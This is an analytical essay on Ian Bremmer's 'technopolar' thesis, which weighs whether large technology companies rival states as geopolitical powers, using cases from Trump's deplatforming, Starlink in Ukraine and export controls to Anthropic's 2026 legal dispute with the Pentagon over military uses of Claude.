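# Ian Bremmer's technopolar thesis: technology companies as powers alongside states

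## What "technopolar" means and which view it opposes

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He argued in *The Technopolar Moment*, an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, that a handful of large technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a 2021 column summarising the essay, he wrote that people ask him all the time whether this will be an American century or a Chinese one, and answered that it may be neither. In 2023 he extended the argument to artificial intelligence in *The AI Power Paradox*, written with Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then head of the start-up Inflection AI. Suleyman is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, as Herrera (2026) notes in *Microsoft AI chief*, and so works for a company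 that the thesis treats as a power.

In his 2021 essay, Bremmer complained that most analysis of the technological contest between the United States and China is "stuck in a statist paradigm", which treats companies as pawns of governments. An analyst of this kind counts Google as an American asset and Huawei as a Chinese one, then asks which government has the advantage. The same issue of the journal, *The divided world*, carried an example of state-centred thinking, "The Inevitable Rivalry" by John Mearsheimer, a leading member of the realist school, which explains world affairs by the competition of states for power and security.

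### Poles and territory

Bremmer adapted "technopolar" from the terms scholars of international relations use for polarity, the number of dominant powers in the world. The Cold War was bipolar, with Washington and Moscow as the two poles. The 1990s were unipolar. Europe after Napoleon was multipolar, with several great powers of similar strength.

The best-known rule for deciding which powers count as poles comes from Kenneth Waltz, who in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) ranked states by their population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. A great power has to do well on the whole list. Apple would do very well on economic capability and perhaps on competence, but it has no territory, population or army.

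The prefix in "technopolar" describes what kind of body a pole can be, whereas the prefixes in "unipolar", "bipolar" and "multipolar" indicate how many poles there are. Bremmer (2021) nevertheless presented the term as the next in that series in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, a video talk about the essay: "Not unipolar, not bipolar, not multipolar, technopolar." Accepting the term means changing Waltz's list. Waltz had left room for this. He granted that states had never been the only actors in world politics, and he thought a theory without states at its centre would become necessary only if other actors came to rival the great powers, rather than a few of the minor ones. In 1979 he saw no sign of it. Bremmer is in effect claiming that the signs have now appeared, and Waltz's condition is a fair standard for judging that claim.

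Territory is on Waltz's list because it has long defined where a state's authority applies. Sovereignty means supreme authority to make and enforce rules within a domain, and a state's domain is its land and the people on it. Bremmer follows convention in tracing this arrangement to the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War. Many historians find little about sovereignty in the treaties, but the date remains a common shorthand. In Bremmer's account, states have since been the ones to wage war and make peace, provide public goods, write laws, and control the movement of people, goods, money and information. He claims that technology companies now do much of this in digital space, a domain without land.

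### The definition

*Technopolarity* (2023), from Bremmer's firm Eurasia Group, defines the term as an emerging world order in which "the largest technology companies rival nation-states as ...". In such an order, control over data, algorithms and servers determines sovereignty and influence, as physical territory and military might did before. The companies in question are the American firms Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent.

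Eurasia Group says these companies have two advantages over states. They dominate what Bremmer calls digital space, the online realm of platforms, cloud services, algorithms and data where companies write the rules. They also supply a growing share of the digital and physical infrastructure that economies and governments depend on.

Bremmer's argument about digital space is that companies set the rules online, where people spend more and more of their lives finding news, work, customers and one another. Through code and terms of service, companies decide what people see, who may sell to them and who may speak, without waiting for a legislature to act. Politicians are subject to these rules too. Bremmer observed in the 2021 essay that in many democracies, a following on Facebook or Twitter gives candidates access to the money and support they need to win office.

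Bremmer's wording on this point has become stronger. In the passage that Democracy Digest's *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?* reproduces from the essay, digital space is a territory that governments "do not and cannot fully control". Two years later Eurasia Group dropped "fully" and wrote that governments do not control it. This is a much stronger claim, since no government fully controls even its own tax base.

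The infrastructure argument is that countries depend on technology companies. Alibaba and Tencent dominate payments, social media, video streaming, online shopping and logistics in China, and Western governments rent cloud computing from Amazon and Microsoft. Bremmer's national security example is the 2020 Russian intrusion into American government networks. He says Microsoft discovered the intrusion and cut it off before the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command had noticed it. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, disclosed the intrusion first, but FireEye was also a private company, so the example still supports his argument.

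Bremmer tends to conflate governments' dependence on technology companies with the companies' rule-making, but the two support different conclusions. A supplier that a government cannot replace has leverage over that government, as a gas exporter does, but this leverage does not give it authority over anyone. Only the claim that companies make the rules in digital space, if it holds, would show that they have a form of sovereignty rather than just influence.

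GZERO Media, which Bremmer also founded, concedes in *What is a technopolar world?* that the world is not yet fully technopolar. In 2023 he began to divide the world into three separate orders, which are described in GZERO Media's *Technopolar world*. The United States alone leads the security order because no other country can send soldiers and military equipment all over the world. The economic order has no single leader because the American and Chinese economies are too entangled to separate, and the European Union, Japan and India are also influential. Technology companies lead only the digital order, which "isn't quite here yet". This thesis is more modest than Eurasia Group's definition, which covers international affairs as a whole. It is also easier to defend if the digital order can be kept separate from the other two, but Bremmer's own examples, which range from elections to espionage,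 suggest that it can't be.

### Wealth, lobbying and the older giants

Bremmer bases his thesis on technology companies' control of the digital space they operate in. He calls them its architects, and they own the data that people leave there. Other businesses operate in physical space, inside the territory of some government that regulates them, well or badly. Bremmer does not argue from size, and he says he never felt this way about oil companies, banks or any other multinational, though some were enormous. Critics often take the thesis to be about size anyway. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won’t Run the World* sets it beside the familiar claim that many corporations are "colossal" next to small countries.

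The technopolar thesis is about companies that make rules themselves rather than lobby others to make them, although lobbying comes into it. Bremmer grants that earlier private powers, including the East India Company, Exxon, the German chemical combine IG Farben, Andrew Carnegie, Henry Ford and J. P. Morgan, had tremendous influence. But they had it through governments, which remained at least nominally in charge even when a company had captured the policy. By contrast, Facebook and Twitter applied their own rules on their own authority when they suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, which Bremmer says is when he first noticed the change.

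The East India Company is a difficult case for Bremmer on that list. It governed much of India, collected taxes there and kept a large army, so it had a far better claim to be "similar to a state" than any technology company has. Bremmer can reply that it held its powers under a royal charter and conquered a country that already existed, whereas Facebook needed no charter and created the digital space it controls. That is a real difference in the source of the power, but it does not show that Facebook's power is greater. If the test is private rule over millions of people, the East India Company met it long before any technology company existed, and its rule ended in 1858 when the British Crown took over the government of India.

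### Three kinds of company

If technology companies are actors in world politics, their aims matter. Political scientists classify governments as democracies, autocracies or hybrids, but they have no such terms for technology companies. Bremmer thinks the usual assumption that these companies all just want to make money is too crude, and he proposes three types that differ in how they regard the state.

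A globalist company seeks open world markets and wants governments to leave it alone. Where they insist on regulating it, it lobbies to shape the rules. The essay gives Apple, Facebook and Google as examples, and in the video Bremmer adds China's Tencent.

A national champion aligns itself with its home state and expects a more fragmented world. Huawei is the clearest example, and the essay also names the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Bremmer compares such companies to Lockheed, the American arms manufacturer, in the twentieth century. He saw Microsoft moving toward this model, along with Amazon to a degree and Google a little.

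The techno-utopian type describes founders more than firms. Techno-utopians expect technology to supersede the state, at least in their own field. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fits best, since Bremmer reads him as expecting cryptocurrencies to replace government-issued money. Elon Musk fits because of his plans to settle Mars and connect computers to brains, and Mark Zuckerberg because of some of his talk about the metaverse, a shared virtual world his company hoped to build.

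Google fits two of Bremmer's types, and Facebook is globalist while its founder is partly utopian. This overlap is consistent with Bremmer's view that companies sit on a spectrum, as governments do between democracy and autocracy, and that the types describe postures a company can change. But the scheme predicts little by itself, because it can accommodate any company that switches sides as a move along the spectrum. Jack Ma's case, which Bremmer mentions in passing, is more informative. Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was a techno-utopian in China, but the Chinese government did not want that model to exist there and ended it with little difficulty.

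### Three futures

In 2021 Bremmer sketched one future for the victory of each type and declined to say which would come about.

If the globalists win, governments keep regulating badly, companies keep shaping the rules in their own favor, and the United States and China avoid a technological cold war. The big companies gain most, since they keep a world market. Bremmer argues that Europe gains too, even though it has no technology giants of its own, because Europeans write more thoughtful rules than Americans or Chinese do and those rules would have more influence in an undivided market. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are sovereign, since Apple is not the supreme authority in its domain if Brussels writes effective rules for it.

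If the national champions win, Beijing keeps forcing its private sector to follow state priorities, Washington increasingly does the same, and digital space splits into two blocs. The two governments and the companies that serve them gain, while globalist companies lose markets. Europe has very little room to act independently, and every other country has to align with one side or the other. This future is close to the statist view that Bremmer opposes, with companies again serving governments.

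Bremmer found the techno-utopian future hardest to describe because it depends so much on where the utopians succeed. If they prevail in currency, central banks matter less, the dollar loses its place as the world's reserve currency, and the United States looks to be in decline. If they build virtual worlds that no government regulates, people expect less of their governments, federal power erodes, and either companies provide the social contract or nobody does. Bremmer expects much more inequality in that case. In the essay's version, which The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes, patriotism becomes "moot" and Facebook takes the place of the public square, civil society and the social safety net.

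When Bremmer revised these forecasts in May 2025, he described the first one differently. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, the globalist future is one where companies displace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order. The summary no longer mentions Europe's rule-writers, and the globalist and techno-utopian futures are now hard to tell apart.

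### Whether the state is finished

States fade away only in the techno-utopian future, which Bremmer does not predict. But his language makes it easy to think he does. In the column that opens with the American or Chinese century, he writes that the internet could make the Westphalian system "a thing of the past", then says a few paragraphs later that it is too soon to mourn the nation-state. In the essay, he asks readers to think of the biggest companies as "similar to states". Axios dropped the word "similar" in its 2021 headline, *Treating tech giants as nation-states*.

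Bremmer concedes that corporations are creations of law and depend on legal and monetary systems that only states provide. The servers, data centres, money and staff behind digital space are all on the territory of governments that can enforce their laws there. States therefore have the means to rein the companies in, but in his view their ability and willingness to use those means vary by country.

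Joel Mathis, writing in The Week when the essay came out, thought this undermined Bremmer's argument. He pointed out that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, and that so far no company can do the same to a government. Apple had just removed a Koran app at China's request, and Zuckerberg was not about to build roads, pay pensions or raise an army. The point about roads and armies is weak, since a company can rival a state without doing everything a state does. The point about breaking up companies is harder to answer. If a government can dissolve a company and chooses not to, the company's authority in digital space lasts only as long as the government's restraint, and "supreme" is the wrong word for it. Bremmer needs to show that this restraint is not really a choice, because governments that try to use their powers against these companies fail or find the consequences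 too severe to try again.

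## Are technology companies powers in their own right?

Laid out in steps, the argument that Bremmer made in 2021 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology companies make and enforce the rules of digital space.
2. More and more of economic, political and military life depends on that space.
3. Governments cannot readily take control of it back.
4. So analysts should treat the largest technology companies as geopolitical actors similar to states.

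The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the companies have leverage of their own, and an analyst who treats them as instruments of Washington or Beijing will misread some events. On the strong reading, they are poles, meaning powers of the same rank as the United States and China. Evidence that establishes the weak reading may give little support to the strong one.

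### The removal of Trump and Parler

The best evidence that companies make and enforce the rules comes from the days after 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Several companies acted against Trump and his supporters without an order from any court or agency. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump. Air Mail reports that Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a Twitter rival that Trump's supporters had used to coordinate the attack, from web hosting and app stores. It also reports that the payment companies PayPal and Stripe refused to handle any more money for Trump's campaign or for accounts that had covered supporters' trips to Washington.

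Bremmer overstates his case when he contrasts the companies with Congress and the judiciary, which he calls "powerless to respond". The House of Representatives impeached Trump a week after the attack, and federal prosecutors later charged more than 1,500 people. The companies' advantage was speed, as they acted against a sitting president within days and on their own judgment.

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, thinks companies get this kind of authority from governments. In a Foreign Policy column excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he points out that governments granted companies their legal privileges. One of his examples is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Parler's lawsuit against Amazon supports his view,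 because Amazon's power to exclude Parler depended on a court allowing it. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to take Parler back, treating the matter as a commercial dispute between a supplier and a customer.

Bremmer told Marketplace (2021) that people used to be citizens only of countries and are increasingly citizens of technology companies too. But after Facebook banned Trump, he still commanded the armed forces until his term ended two weeks later. Twitter reinstated him in 2022 and Meta in 2023. In January 2025, days after he returned to office, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. That month he also pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the Capitol attack, which no company could have done. Companies write and apply the rules of digital space from day to day, as the first premise requires, but they are not the supreme authority there.

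### Starlink in Ukraine

Bremmer's favourite example of military dependence is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025), the sequel to his 2021 essay, opens with it. SpaceX connected Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, at no cost, and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage of Russian-occupied Crimea to attack Russian warships with sea drones. Musk refused despite pleas from the Pentagon, saying he feared escalation. Bremmer concludes that a private citizen had "unilaterally thwarted a military operation".

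Governments played a larger part in the rescue than this suggests. A Reuters investigation, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), found that SpaceX had been discussing Starlink for Ukraine with the US government before the invasion. Poland has since bought about 25,000 terminals, roughly half of Ukraine's total, and pays for their subscriptions.

Accounts of Musk's refusal differ. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. According to Snopes (2023), Isaacson corrected himself after Musk objected, saying that coverage had never extended to Crimea and that Musk had declined to add it. Bremmer follows the corrected version. Euromaidan Press' *UP* cites witnesses who told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that Musk did switch the service off during the attack.

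Musk also had a legal defence. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk says he didn't turn on Starlink near Crimea* quotes him as saying that US sanctions covered Crimea and that SpaceX could not connect it without explicit government approval. The rules partly support him. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, generally permitted telecommunications with Crimea but excluded the "provision, sale, or lease" of transmission capacity, such as satellite capacity. "Provision" would seem to cover a free service too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes of a companion licence that OFAC could approve exceptions case by case, but those exceptions were for personal communications, not a drone attack on a fleet. SpaceX would therefore probably have needed Washington's permission. Still, Musk first said he refused because he wanted to avoid escalating the war, and brought up sanctions only later.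 Snopes asked the Treasury whether sanctions forbade the service but had received no reply by publication.

Musk added that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to connect Crimea, but that none came. This is his own, flattering account, but if it is true, the US government could have overruled him and did not, so "unilaterally" is too strong a word. He also had not promised anyone the service. Copp (2023), in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*, points out that Musk had no military contract at the time and was giving terminals away.

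Two months after Bremmer's essay came out, Reuters reported an episode that supports him much better. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told SpaceX staff around 30 September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets, and a Ukrainian military official said the encirclement of the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took Beryslav and Kherson anyway. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error. The Crimea sanctions did not apply to Kherson, and in this case Musk withdrew a service that an army was using in battle.

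Starlink also counts against one of Walt's arguments. Three months before the invasion, he wrote that people in an emergency turn to the government, not to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. But two days into the war, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk for Starlink on Twitter, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was on. Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, told Reuters that "the whole state was preserved". Walt may well be right about citizens, but he did not consider that a government might itself need rescuing.

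The US government responded to the Crimea affair by asking for firmer terms. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that the military needs assurances that commercial systems will be available in wartime. Defense News (2023) reported that the Pentagon already had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023 without disclosing the terms. The research firm Quilty Space puts the agreement at $537 million. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) reports that two contracts gave 3,000 Ukrainian terminals access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of the network.

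A contract gives the Pentagon rights against SpaceX that it lacked in 2022, but it doesn't provide an alternative to Starlink. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, while its nearest rival, the European service OneWeb, had about 650. Taiwan is building its own system partly because its officials worry about Musk's business in China. Poland pays for several systems at once so that it will still have service if it loses one.

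The premise about dependence is therefore sound, at least for Ukraine. Because Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink, Musk had leverage over the country, and he used it to withhold a service. But this did not give him authority over Ukrainians.

### Can governments take control back?

Beijing's treatment of Jack Ma suggests that governments can take control back from technology companies. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. All of this happened before Bremmer published his original essay. In his 2025 essay he writes that Beijing has "reasserted total control over its tech sector". Yet in 2023 Eurasia Group still counted Alibaba and Tencent among the companies with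 power comparable to that of major states. These two claims are hard to reconcile.

The United States is a better test of the thesis than China, which a defender might call a special case because its government faces no independent courts and had walled off its internet long before. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, notes in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022) that the government went ahead with the order even though it harmed Apple and Intel, both globalist companies in Bremmer's terms. Walt makes a similar point about Huawei, which lost its supply of chips because a government decided to block the sales.

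Washington accepted these losses deliberately. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes an account by the researcher Graham Webster, based on interviews, in which the Biden administration bet that holding China back would be worth the lost exports. Bremmer himself reports that the export controls then spread to a vast array of goods. So a government used its powers against the interests of its own largest companies, found the losses bearable and went further. However, the controls apply to physical goods crossing a border, and Washington has made no comparable effort to write the rules of Facebook or YouTube.

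In 2022 the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for platforms on illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services. Drezner recalls that when Musk bought Twitter, the European commissioner Thierry Breton told him that "the bird will fly by our rules", and Musk had no answer. Bremmer thinks the laws did little to reduce the companies' control. The fines so far give his view some support. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, sums that either company earns in a few days.

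But Bremmer's explanation for Europe's caution weakens his thesis. He writes that foreign governments hesitate to crack down on American companies partly because they fear a backlash from Washington. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton from entering the United States over his part in regulating American platforms. To the extent that fear of such retaliation deters Brussels, it is yielding to the American government rather than to the companies.

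Lucía Bosoer's *Between retreat and return* (2026) gives an account that fits all three cases. It revisits *The Retreat of the State*, the 1996 book in which the political economist Susan Strange argued that authority was passing from states to markets. Strange had noticed companies keeping what amounted to embassies in Brussels and Washington. Now states send diplomats to Silicon Valley. Denmark appointed the first technology ambassador in 2017, and the EU opened an office there in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65% of the global cloud computing market in 2024. Bosoer nevertheless finds no clear sign that the state is retreating. Governments that notice how much they depend on a few companies start demanding "digital sovereignty". The United States is among the few that don't, arguably because most of the companies are American. But Bosoer thinks companies may increasingly challenge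 their home state as well, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

### SpaceX on Waltz's list

One way to choose between the weak conclusion and the strong one is to test a company against Waltz's criteria for a great power, which has to do well on all of them. SpaceX is a fair company to test because its network has directly affected a war. It also had to publish its finances in May 2026, because US securities law requires companies that want to sell shares to the public to issue a prospectus.

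SpaceX has no population or territory of its own. Its Starlink service had 10.3 million subscribers across 164 countries and territories in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but they are customers who live under the laws of those places. SpaceX also has about 9,600 satellites in orbit, a resource that almost no state matches.

SpaceX's economic capability is modest. Its 2025 revenue, including Musk's social network X and his AI company xAI, was $18.7 billion, one-fifth of it from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The company lost $4.9 billion, and 200 companies in the S&P 500 had higher revenue, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Ukraine, a poor country at war, has a GDP about ten times SpaceX's revenue.

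SpaceX launches satellites for armed forces but has none of its own. Its technical competence is clear, but its political stability is harder to judge. Musk holds 85% of the votes, according to another Fortune report (2026), and nobody can say how the company would behave under a successor.

A richer company would rate higher on economic capability but not on population, territory or arms. Bosoer notes that Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026, more than the GDP of several countries. This common comparison overstates the companies' economic size, because market value reflects all of a company's expected future profits, while GDP measures one year's output.

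Bremmer could object that companies naturally fail Waltz's list because he drew it up for states. Waltz's other condition avoids that problem because it applies to non-state actors, which would have to rival the great powers and not just a few minor ones. Musk could refuse Ukraine, but Ma could not resist Beijing, and Apple and Intel could not stop Washington. The premises therefore support the weak conclusion well, but they don't show that technology companies are poles.

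Bremmer's caveats also fit the weak conclusion. He grants in the 2021 essay, as The Week quotes it, that companies "face constraints on their power to act". In his column from the same year, he calls their takeover of state functions "to some extent a policy choice", whereas a great power's rank does not depend on another government's policy choice.

### The revision of 2025

In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer writes that none of his three futures has arrived. He now sees a technopolar United States, where technology companies and their owners increasingly shape national policy, facing a statist China, where the Communist Party controls the companies. Most other countries have to align with one or the other.

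He also revised his view of the techno-utopians. In 2021 they wanted to leave the state behind, but by 2025, according to his summary for GZERO Media, some of them were trying to capture it. His main example is again Musk, whose actions Bremmer calls a "leveraged buyout" of the US government. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which purged tens of thousands of civil servants and acquired confidential data on millions of Americans.

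Bremmer's revision of his thesis concedes a good deal to Drezner. In 2022 Drezner responded to Bremmer's remark that companies are rewarded for recasting themselves as national champions by saying that this sounded like traditional great-power politics. He added that capital depends on the state at least as much as the state depends on capital. Three years later Bremmer wrote that most frontier technologies need state backing to grow, and that alignment with Washington has become "a strategic necessity". The poles in his revised thesis are also two countries, the same two he had earlier suggested might not dominate the century.

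In 2021 Bremmer set technology companies apart from older giants such as Carnegie and Morgan because the older ones had to work through governments. But capturing Washington is also a way of working through a government, a further difficulty that Bremmer does not address. While the capture lasts, he could reasonably reply that Musk's influence in the White House came on top of X and Starlink, and that Morgan had no equivalent of either.

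It lasted about two more weeks. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and was soon feuding with Trump in public, partly over a spending bill that Congress later passed. Trump threatened to end the government contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then retracted the threat. It had already alarmed NASA's lawyers, who, according to Reuters, felt forced to explore whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was terminating its contract.

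The break between Musk and Trump counts against the claim of capture, because someone who had captured the government would not normally lose all say in it after a quarrel with the president. Bremmer had written that the partnership "may yet fray", so the break does not refute him outright. It also supports the weaker claim about leverage, since each man could threaten something the other needed and neither went through with it. By November Musk was dining at the White House again. But the two sides were not equally dependent on each other. Given some years and enough money, the US government could get another company to build a spacecraft, but SpaceX could not find another customer like the US government.

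### Companies or their owners?

Musk himself gave the order over Kherson and quarrelled with Trump, so it is a little odd to describe either as the act of a company. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) attribute this power to individual owners in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum of six essays in the Review of International Studies. They argue that personal wealth, technological mastery and monopoly allow people such as Musk, Jeff Bezos, Thiel and Zuckerberg to bypass state authority and become "quasi-sovereign actors". They compare these owners to the chartered corporations of early modern Europe, such as the East India Company.

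Drezner is one of the forum's authors, though in 2022 he had called the idea of treating technology companies as states with increasingly unchecked influence "bonkers". This does not necessarily mean he changed his mind, because even then he granted that the companies have some independent effect on world politics. A person can think that Zuckerberg has too much power over several states without thinking that Meta resembles a state.

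Looking at owners explains some things that Bremmer's scheme leaves obscure, such as why SpaceX staff cut off an army's service on Musk's word. But it covers fewer companies, because while Musk and Zuckerberg control the shareholder votes at theirs, Apple and Microsoft have hired chief executives whom a board can dismiss. Governments can also get hold of a person more easily than a company. Jack Ma disappeared from public view for about three months after his speech in October 2020, while Alibaba carried on trading.

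## Does AI shift power from states to companies?

Bremmer and Suleyman argued in 2023 that AI shifts power from states to companies, at least outside China. They said it speeds up the rise of technology companies and extends that rise beyond digital space to the rest of the economy and to war.

They begin with the technology, which is improving very fast. They wrote that developers had increased the computation behind the most powerful models tenfold every year for a decade. The research group Epoch AI puts the growth at four to five times a year, which is still very fast. AI is also easy to copy. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source developers had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size, and Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet within days. The same system can serve civilian and military ends, since one that diagnoses diseases might also be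 able to design a new disease. Washington and Beijing both want AI, and each fears the other's lead more than the technology itself, so neither will agree to slow down.

These features make governing AI urgent and progressively harder, a problem Bremmer and Suleyman call the AI power paradox. By itself, the paradox shows only that governments are in trouble. To show that companies gain at their expense, Bremmer and Suleyman add that outside China a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. Because these companies guard their algorithms and computing power, nobody else understands most of what they are building. Governments meanwhile write rules slowly. The European Union, for example, took a decade or more to regulate the older platforms. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that AI is more likely to undermine state power than bolster it, and that for the next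 few years a few businesses will largely determine AI's course "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

They do not predict what will happen to those businesses. The leading companies may keep their advantage, or smaller developers may overtake them as AI spreads out of control. "Either way," they write, "the AI revolution will take place outside government." But the difference matters greatly to the technopolar thesis. If a few companies keep the best models to themselves, they have something that states need. If anyone can download an equally good model, states lose power without companies gaining it, because both lose their hold on AI and nobody becomes a pole.

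Some of this spread has already happened through Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies, including Airbnb, have begun to adopt these models, which are cheap, easy to customise and good. No American AI company decides what Airbnb may do with such a model, and the US government cannot recall a file that people all over the world have already copied.

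That much fits the 2023 article. "Outside government" fits less well, because Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say China has integrated its technology companies into the state. Beijing can't take back the models Chinese companies have already released, but it could stop them from releasing more. Washington could also restrict who uses Chinese models in the United States.

### Money, machines and the decision to wait

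Companies almost certainly lead the development of AI. Adam Segal, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, since it leaves out military research and sets a research budget against investment of every kind, but only a very large correction would close a gap of more than thirty to one. The sums have since grown. Froman says in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that American companies planned at least $650 billion of AI-related capital spending for 2026.

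Companies also own most of the computing power in AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, though its data covered only 10–20% of the total.

Companies that own the models and machines can decide what to build, when, and for whom. In spring 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, declined to release its model Mythos to the public, citing safety concerns, and instead showed it to the US government and selected companies. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, recounts this in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026).

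That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying training of its next model. This is the kind of private decision about AI's course that Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind. But Anthropic can delay only its own model, and its competitors remain free to continue with theirs.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can lead AI development and still have to obey a government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence on whether governments can command AI companies.

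American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual restrictions for this work but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and fire at targets without human approval. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

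In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Amodei answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for companies from rival states, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

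Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described such a ban as a death sentence for any company that relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within days. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

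Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation made under a military procurement statute, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

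The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under a 2018 supply chain law. In April it declined to pause the designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

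According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held its motives irrelevant, because the law defines a supply chain risk by what a company does, not why. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch, but the judges replied that it still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

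The Pentagon stopped using Claude around the start of October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Citing the BBC, 吳 (2026) reports in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* that the military had relied on Claude until then, including for operations against Iran, and so missed its own August deadline. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

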